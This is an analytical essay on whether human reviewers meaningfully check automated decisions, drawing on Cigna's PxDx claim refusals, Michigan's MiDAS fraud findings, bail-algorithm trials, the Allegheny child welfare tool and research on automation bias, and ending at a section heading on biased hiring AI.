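In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor who bills Cigna enters one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure medically necessary. If the codes match the list, the software pays the claim. If they don't, it marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

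Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's medical directors signed claim refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former company doctor said. According to Cigna's records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews, assuming that a full-time doctor works 150 hours a month.

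| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | a third of one |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 hours | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 83 |

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of refusals per doctor also limits how long each review could have taken. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who spent 300 hours on those claims alone would have had about nine seconds for each.

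Cigna introduced PxDx because reviewing claims carefully before refusing them was expensive. Ordinarily, staff entered a claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said that refusing a claim this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, said paying small claims had been cheaper than reviewing them. Nobody had opened the files for these small claims before PxDx either, but patients had benefited because Cigna paid.

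In a 2014 presentation, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would then refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A full review costing a few hundred dollars would have wiped out that saving, but five minutes of a doctor's time would cost only about $17 if the doctor costs $200 an hour. This leaves out the expense of obtaining records from the patient's own doctor, which could be larger. Even so, a doctor could have spent much longer than one second on each claim without using up the saving.

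Muney said having doctors review each refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and says it has sped up payments to doctors for common, fairly cheap procedures. The company used it for about 50 such procedures, including chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and only after treatment, so nobody went without care because of a refusal. In a longer statement, Cigna says the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and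 that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

If the 94 per cent payment rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about five million claims, and doctors received quick payment for the other 4.7 million. Cigna could have kept this benefit while reviewing the refusals more slowly, because the payments didn't need a medical director's signature. Whether PxDx is AI matters little, because a short list of codes can produce a refusal that nobody examines as easily as a complicated model can.

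Cigna's more important claim is that its doctors did examine the refusals. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's statement that a physician individually reviews each unmatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which Cigna and patients suing it each summarise their case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

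A weakness of this defence is that the software has already checked whether the diagnosis is on the list. A second or two may be enough for a doctor to confirm the result, but doing so adds nothing. It is far too little time to judge whether this particular patient needed the test. Cigna can answer that doctors used their medical judgement earlier, when they wrote the coverage policies. That may well be adequate for most patients, but somebody still has to notice when a policy doesn't fit a patient.

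Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

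ProPublica reports that Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, less than half the appeal rate for Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. If patients appealed against 5 per cent of the 300,000 refusals, the doctor's signature would be the only human check on the other 285,000.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 and hope to represent others whose claims it refused through PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The ruling addresses whether a process like the one alleged would count as a decision by a doctor. It doesn't establish how long Cigna's doctors spent reviewing claims, because a court assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

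The plaintiffs' insurance plans required a medical director to determine what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement. The court disagreed, holding that the plain language of the plans did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It therefore allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms.

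A California statute also allows only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals to make such refusals. The court concluded that, on the facts alleged, the software was refusing the claims, and that doctors who averaged 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee it. This part of the plaintiffs' case will be weaker if the trial evidence shows that the doctors took much longer.

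The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the refused benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, from the remaining claims. Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx did not handle their bills, and they had no evidence that it did. Patients evidently find it hard to learn whether a system like this refused their insurance claim, let alone how long a doctor looked at it.

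In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). A *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed later that month shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. The filing proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class, with arguments on that request running until March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027.

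### Michigan's fraud findings

Even an accurate figure for review time wouldn't be enough to determine how many of Cigna's refusals were wrong. Somebody would have to re-examine the cases, as the state of Michigan did after its unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraudulent claims and set penalties. MiDAS settled some cases by itself and passed others to an investigator. Early news reports covered the fully automated cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the findings the state had checked were wrong, and the Associated Press (2017) gave the number checked as 22,427.

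*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The error rate fell somewhat once the state had finished its review.

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
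| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong. This is some evidence that the investigators helped, but MiDAS didn't assign cases to them at random, so they may have received cases in which fraud was easier or harder to prove. The table also includes only people who were penalized, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. If investigators cleared many people, they helped more than the table shows.

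However, a reversal rate of 44 per cent is very poor for a safeguard. Even after an investigator had handled the case, a fraud finding was nearly as likely to be reversed as confirmed.

The state says that in most of the reversed fraud cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Software can find an overpayment by comparing records, but deciding whether somebody lied usually requires asking them for an explanation and considering the answer.

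The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published three months earlier, explains what went wrong in the cases that involved staff. The agency had by then re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of those reversals, it had spread a claimant's wages evenly over a quarter, so that people appeared to have been earning in weeks when they had no work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with annual income.

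More time would have done little to prevent these errors. An investigator who accepted the agency's averaging would have reached the same wrong answer however long they took, unless they used the extra time to ask employers for weekly pay records. Even those requests often failed during the re-examination, when the agency said it struggled to get employers to comply. It reversed the finding when they didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have committed fraud.

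Reversals unrelated to averaging made up about 13 per cent of the cases re-examined. Extra time is more likely to help with some of these. In 15 per cent of all reversals, the agency managed to contact the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5 per cent it already held information that had arrived after the original decision. An investigator with fewer cases could have telephoned the claimant or waited for more information to arrive by post. But neither announcement gives the time investigators spent on each case, so Michigan's figures can't show how much longer reviews improve accuracy.

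In August 2015, the agency stopped using software to decide fraud cases and assigned them to trained staff. Two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Polish job seekers and British job applicants

When nobody has re-examined the cases, people often judge reviewers by how frequently they disagree with the software. Advisers in Poland's employment offices, for example, rarely changed the category the software had given a job seeker.

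The advisers were overworked, and some of their managers discouraged or prohibited changes. The low override rate may be due to these pressures and provide very little evidence that the software categorised people well.

The Polish authorities could have learned more by comparing offices where managers let advisers change categories with offices where managers prohibited it. If advisers made far more changes where they were allowed to, the prohibitions were hiding disagreement. If changes were equally rare in both, heavy caseloads or good software would be more likely explanations, and the authorities could have tested which it was by giving some advisers fewer cases.

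British employers may also overestimate how much their staff contribute to hiring decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reports, based on evidence from more than 30 employers, that many are probably making solely automated hiring decisions. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected applicants.

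The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants, so "many" is not an estimate for British employers in general. Volunteers may be more confident than other employers that they are following the law, so the problem could be more common among employers that did not take part.

In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks job candidates green, amber or red. A hiring manager looks mainly at the green ones, reviews some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button to reject them. The successful candidate may have had a thorough human assessment.

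Employers save time by treating candidates this way. In another of the ICO's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or more than five months of one person's work. If a manager instead gave five minutes each to the 500 highest-scoring applicants and two seconds each to the rest, the whole job would take 47 hours, an average of 17 seconds per applicant. An employer that reported only the average would conceal that 95 per cent of applicants got two seconds, including nearly all of those it rejected. Review time therefore needs to be measured separately for refusals.

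The ICO doesn't count every automatic rejection as a decision. Software that removes applicants who answer that they have no right to work in the UK applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. Cigna's code matching would be a difficult case under this reasoning, because the software applies a fixed list but the outcome is a conclusion that a patient didn't need a test, and two doctors could disagree about that.

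In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO announced the findings and called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment. Many of the employers already had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection. But they didn't think they were making automated decisions, so they hadn't told candidates about them or put in place the safeguards the law requires.

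### What review time and override rates can prove

Review time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. If a file takes two minutes to read and the reviewer approved the refusal in two seconds, she didn't read it. If she took 20 minutes, she may have read it carefully, left it open during a phone call, or carefully applied a faulty rule, as Michigan's investigators may have done. The time needed also depends on the question. A few seconds can be enough to spot that a claimant's birth date is in the future.

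The override rate is harder to interpret. With *p* for the share of refusals that are wrong, *c* for the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one and *e* for the chance that she overturns a right one, as before, the override rate is

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *e*

An outsider sees only the total number of overrides, which can be the same for very different reviewers. Each loan officer in the table below reviews 1,000 refusals and overrides ten (1 per cent).

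| Software and reviewer | Wrong refusals before review | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful officer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Poor software, officer who seldom looks | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Poor software, officer who overrides at random | 200 | 2 | 8 | 206 |

A regulator who saw only the 1 per cent override rate couldn't tell the best of these banks from the worst. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because an officer who overrides 200 refusals in 1,000 might be correcting bad decisions by the software or ignoring good ones. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by picking files at random.

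The software can also be accurate while reviewers aren't checking its decisions. If it is wrong once in 100 refusals, an officer may gradually stop reading the files, and for a long time this will do little harm. The harm grows if, for example, a faulty update makes 20 refusals in 100 wrong. The override rate of an officer who reads the files should then rise sharply. If an officer's rate stays at 1 per cent, she isn't checking, although the same rate could have come from careful checking before the update.

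The surest way to distinguish between the explanations is to have someone independent re-examine a random sample of the refusals that reviewers approved. A sample of 400 would normally be enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within about five percentage points, even if there were 300,000 refusals in total. At half an hour each, the checks would take 200 hours, twice as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000.

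## Whether human overrides correct more errors than they introduce

To tell whether a reviewer improves on its software, a bank has to count both the errors she missed and the correct decisions she overrode. Re-examining the refusals she upheld reveals only the errors she missed.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Let *e* be the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. (In the earlier formulas *e* stood for the reviewer's own mistakes, which are now *f*.) After review, the share of decisions that are wrong is

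*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the software errs in 5 per cent of cases, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the correct decisions. She leaves 2.5 per cent of all decisions wrong and adds errors in another 2.85 per cent, so the error rate rises from 5 to 5.35 per cent. This happens because the software makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so overriding 3 per cent of the correct ones adds more errors than she removes.

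If the reviewer sees only contested decisions and 40 per cent of them are wrong, she cuts their error rate to 21.8 per cent. The 40 per cent is an assumption, but Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about twice that share of appealed refusals in 2024.

Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which for this reviewer is about 5.7 per cent. The table applies the same figures to 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and assumes that people contest 200.

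| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 250 | 285 | 535 |
| The 200 contested, 40% of them wrong | 40 | 4 | 464 |

Review on request gives a better result here than reviewing every case, with a fiftieth of the work. Extending review to the other 9,800 cases would introduce more errors than it corrected, because only 4.3 per cent of those decisions are wrong. But 420 people with wrong decisions did not request a review, so their decisions are not corrected.

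If a more careful reviewer wrongly overturns only 1 per cent of correct decisions, reviewing every case leaves 345 errors, while reviewing only the contested cases leaves 461. A bank with reviewers this good would have a reason to review every file, if it could afford to. The case for limiting review to people who ask for it is therefore stronger when reviewers are less careful.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

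To measure *c* and *f*, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong, but the decision often determines whether they can find out. A bank learns whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it lends to her, and a court learns whether a defendant would have committed a crime before trial only if a judge releases him. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Evaluating an algorithm only on defendants whom judges released can make it look better than it is. Suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, but judges detain 20 of them who seem dangerous. Researchers can observe only what the other 80 did. If the judges were right about the 20, the algorithm appears safer than it is because its worst mistakes are missing from the data.

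### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

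A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient, which doesn't make her worse at recognising who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

The researchers estimated this for people whom judges had detained by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. The judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of them, so the researchers could plot each judge's misconduct rate against release rate and extend the line to an imaginary judge who released everybody. They repeated this for increasingly strict cut-offs on the algorithm's score.

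An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than they would have by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The judges appear to have detained defendants who posed less risk than those they released. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 15.9 per cent among the people they released, but would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 per cent of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. This last figure is uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7 per cent estimate would change it by about six points.

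These findings depend heavily on the method. When the researchers didn't use the random allocation and made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. The extrapolated line is plausible because many judges released nearly everyone, so it doesn't have to extend far beyond the data.

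The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues did, so their advantage probably came from information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

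Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges more reliably than they could identify which judges were skilled, which makes it hard for a court to let only the better judges override. The judges averaged about 600 cases each. A loan officer who reviews 60 contested refusals a month would need ten months to build a record that long, and even that might not be enough to tell whether she was skilled.

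These judges usually made up their minds from a short written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Defence lawyers contributed little, and the judges weren't hearing appeals. The study is strong evidence against quick overrides by officials who review every case, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who has an applicant's objections and documents.

### The Dane County trial

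Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested an algorithm's advice in a randomized trial from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. In half of first hearings after an arrest, judicial officers saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and a recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. In the other half, they decided without this advice.

Random assignment solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people and the judge releases 700 of them without payment. Without the score, 140 of the 700 offend again, and with it only 120 do. Nobody knows how many of the other 300 in each half would have offended, but the two halves should contain about the same number of potential offenders. The judge released 20 fewer potential offenders with the score, so she must have required bail from about 20 more. Because she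 released 700 people in each half, she must also have released 20 more harmless people. She therefore made about 40 fewer errors with the score, however many of the 300 would have offended.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in about 30 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the error rate. The judge showed no clear sign of getting better at choosing which recommendations to override.

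The score alone would have done worse than the judge, because it was harsher and would have required more people to pay bail who would not have offended anyway. No defendants had their cases decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate. They found the judge clearly preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends. At lower values they could not tell which was better. Decisions by Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, were also less accurate than the judge's.

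The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. In the mid-Atlantic study, Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any difference in severity. In Dane County, the score's severity counted against it, and a lower cut-off for release might have improved its results.

The Dane County score also seems to have been a weak predictor. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) write in the summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. When a score predicts poorly, judges have more errors to correct and lose less by ignoring it.

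Griffin and colleagues found that the score changed decisions. Among people at the second-highest level of risk for new crimes, the share released without payment fell from 58 to 45 per cent when officials saw it. But across all defendants, 28 per cent of the group with scores committed new offences, compared with 27 per cent of the other group, and time in jail didn't change significantly either. The researchers estimate that the bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If so, even perfect overrides could have prevented few crimes, though they could still have spared harmless people from paying.

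A newer trial in four Utah counties makes it even harder to say which overrides are errors. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases and found that judges were harsher than the PSA. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score, the PSA recommended release but the judge required cash bail. With the score, the figure was 46.1 per cent.

Whether the score improved judges' decisions depends largely on how much weight one gives to the burden of bail. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave it, the more often their results favoured showing judges the score. They also distinguished between people whom bail would deter, people who would behave well either way, people who would offend either way, and people whom bail would make more likely to offend. Requiring bail from someone who would offend either way does not prevent the offence, but it counts as correct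 if decisions are judged only on whether the person was dangerous.

Imai and colleagues dealt with unobserved outcomes by assuming that defendants with similar files would have behaved similarly. That is a strong assumption in most courts, but it is more plausible in Utah, where judges decided without a hearing, using only documents that the researchers also obtained.

### Child welfare staff and wrong scores

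The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the best evidence that staff can catch a machine's mistakes. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a tool that produces a score from 1 to 20. For some time after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault fed it wrong inputs, often zeros where a family's record should have produced a higher number. As a result, staff unknowingly saw wrong scores in some cases.

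De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required staff to investigate.

Staff were good at noticing risks that the score did not reflect. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. When a call should have had the tool's highest warning, they were about as likely to investigate it no matter how low the displayed score was.

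Staff were less good at recognising false alarms. The tool labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They turned down 43 per cent of the calls labelled mandatory by mistake, but also 34 per cent of all calls with that label, which suggests only a modest ability to tell mistaken labels from correct ones. The need for approval may have discouraged some overrides.

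Nobody could observe what would have happened to children whose cases staff didn't investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore judged decisions against the corrected score, an imperfect standard because a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction. They also found that, among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators offered the family services in more than half of those with an understated score and in 15 per cent of the others. So staff had found families who, in the judgement of the social workers who visited them, needed help, not just calls the software had scored wrongly.

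Staff probably succeeded in large part because of the kind of error involved. The faulty tool was missing facts that staff could still find in the county's records, and callers told them more. Staff had also learned to assess these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The bail judges mostly faced a harder task, because an algorithm's ordinary mistakes are failed predictions, which can happen even when everything in the file is correct.

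If a bank has recorded an applicant's repaid debt as unpaid, her situation is like that of the Allegheny families, and a reviewer who opens the right record can help her. If the bank's data are correct but the software has misjudged her prospects, the reviewer's situation is closer to that of the bail judges.

### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence that contradicts it, such as when an officer upholds a refusal even though a payslip shows it was wrong. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

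Psychologists attribute much of this bias to how people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey reached that conclusion in 2010 from studies in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. People with several tasks spend less effort on whatever seems reliable, and they are especially likely to skip an independent check when their mental workload is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some users think the system's judgement is better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

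Skipping checks can also be a sensible use of time from the reviewer's point of view. If checking a refusal takes five minutes and one refusal in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who never misses an error needs more than eight hours, on average, to find one. If 40 in 100 are wrong, she finds one every 12 or 13 minutes. Contested cases therefore give a reviewer more errors to correct and more reason to keep looking for them.

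Checking can be difficult as well as slow. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more to an output the harder it is to verify.

Some reviewers defer to an algorithm more to avoid blame than from inattention. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks for certain decisions. If someone she released offends, a judge can point to the algorithm's advice if she followed it, but has only her own judgement to point to if she went against it.

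Some experiments find that holding reviewers accountable reduces automation bias, but the effect depends on which mistakes other people can see. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, while misconduct barely changed. A judge's career can end if a released defendant commits a crime, but jailing a harmless person attracts no attention. Loan officers have a similar reason to uphold refusals if their bank reprimands them for bad loans but never hears about the good applicants it turned away.

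### Time pressure, high stakes and rare errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. Radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

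These figures describe how people respond to advice when almost a third of it is wrong. Experiments need frequent errors because, if only 1 per cent of suggestions were wrong, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 errors. Such experiments may therefore understate how much attention fades over months of correct advice. They may also overstate the problem, since radiologists in practice are responsible for real patients.

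A more recent pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested the effect of time pressure. Medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The harmful switches made up about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, but under time pressure they left the experts' estimates further from the truth. The numbers are small, and the researchers relied on descriptive statistics.

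This suggests that time pressure may not fully explain reviewers' mistakes. Relieving it may make mistakes less serious without making them less common. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who had more at stake took longer over their decisions, yet tended to defer more to wrong AI advice. That was a trend rather than a firm result, but it is another reason not to assume that a long review is a careful one.

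Sending reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong doesn't guarantee good results either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong, so *e* was 62 per cent, high enough that even a mediocre reviewer ought to help. Seeing the model's two best answers improved people's accuracy mainly where the model was right and did not meaningfully improve it where the model was wrong. This gap did not appear when participants answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. Showing reviewers the software's answer can evidently lower *c* in the cases the software gets wrong.

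Laboratory results may still exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and were paid to finish quickly. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work, although the mammogram experiment is an exception.

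An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. Its author wants randomised trials of human oversight before organisations use high-risk systems. Green similarly demands that agencies prove their reviewers effective. The Dane County trial suggests such trials are feasible, although enrolling cases took two and a half years and following them up took another two.

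### Doctors working with language models

Early evidence showed physicians relying too little on a language model, although such models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers and so might be expected to worsen automation bias. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without help from a language model. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access to it must have ignored many of its better answers or never asked for them.

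That trial used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises later work. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion, but they weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Reviews of such studies, also published in 2026, found that doctors with language models usually did better than doctors without them, by widely varying amounts.

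Physicians can also accept wrong advice from a language model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. The same doctors may both ignore good advice, which raises *f*, and accept bad advice, which lowers *c*.

These results are evidence against the idea that a professional's final check reliably improves a capable model's answer. They are weaker evidence about the value of a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't. Most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. A physician who reads the same text as the model can't examine the patient or ask another question. The better bail judges and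 the Allegheny staff seem to have gained their advantage from information the model lacked.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. It doesn't establish that they would have noticed a wrong one, because doctors who had barely read the chatbot's material would have written the same notes.

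## Whether human review adds discrimination

A reviewer who corrects more errors than she adds may still make a bank's decisions less fair if most of the people she helps belong to one group. The overall error rate can hide this.

A disparity can also exist without discrimination. If a bank refuses 20 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, the women may have had lower incomes, or the bank may have refused women it would have accepted if they were men. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing people who pose the same risk. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did this for bail in New York City, where courts assigned cases to judges almost at random. They attributed two-thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' release rates to the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. Human decisions can be unequal to begin with, so showing that reviewers are biased isn't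 enough to show that review adds discrimination.

### Three ways that review can lead to unequal outcomes

Reviewers may pass on a bias that the software already has. If a bank's software marks down everyone from one neighbourhood, a loan officer who approves its refusals leaves that bias in place without adding to it. Reviewers may also override the software more readily for some groups than for others. Where review happens only on request, one group may ask less often, so most corrections go to people in other groups.

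Unequal overrides can create a disparity even if the software treats two groups identically. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 30 per cent of the defendants in each group, and judges follow all of those recommendations. Of the defendants the algorithm would release, the judges also detain 10 per cent in one group and 15 per cent in the other. They therefore detain 37 per cent of the first group and 40.5 per cent of the second, and the gap of 3.5 percentage points comes entirely from their overrides.

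Overrides can also shrink a disparity, and the judges don't have to notice the software's bias for this to happen. Let *r* be the share of a group that the algorithm recommends detaining, *u* the share of those people whom judges release anyway, and *v* the share of the others whom judges detain. The share of the group in detention is then

*r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*v*

Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 40 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another. In both groups, judges release a fifth of the people it would detain and detain a tenth of the people it would release. The judges therefore detain 38 per cent of the first group and 31 per cent of the second, so the gap falls from ten percentage points to seven even though they ignored group membership. A smaller gap after review is therefore weak evidence that reviewers recognised a bias and corrected it.

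Whether review adds discrimination also depends on what reviewed decisions are compared with. They can be more biased than the software's own decisions and still less biased than the decisions people made before they had the software. A bank deciding whether to remove its reviewers needs to compare reviewed decisions with those of the software alone. If it is still deciding whether to buy the software, it needs to compare them with the decisions of unaided staff.

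### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

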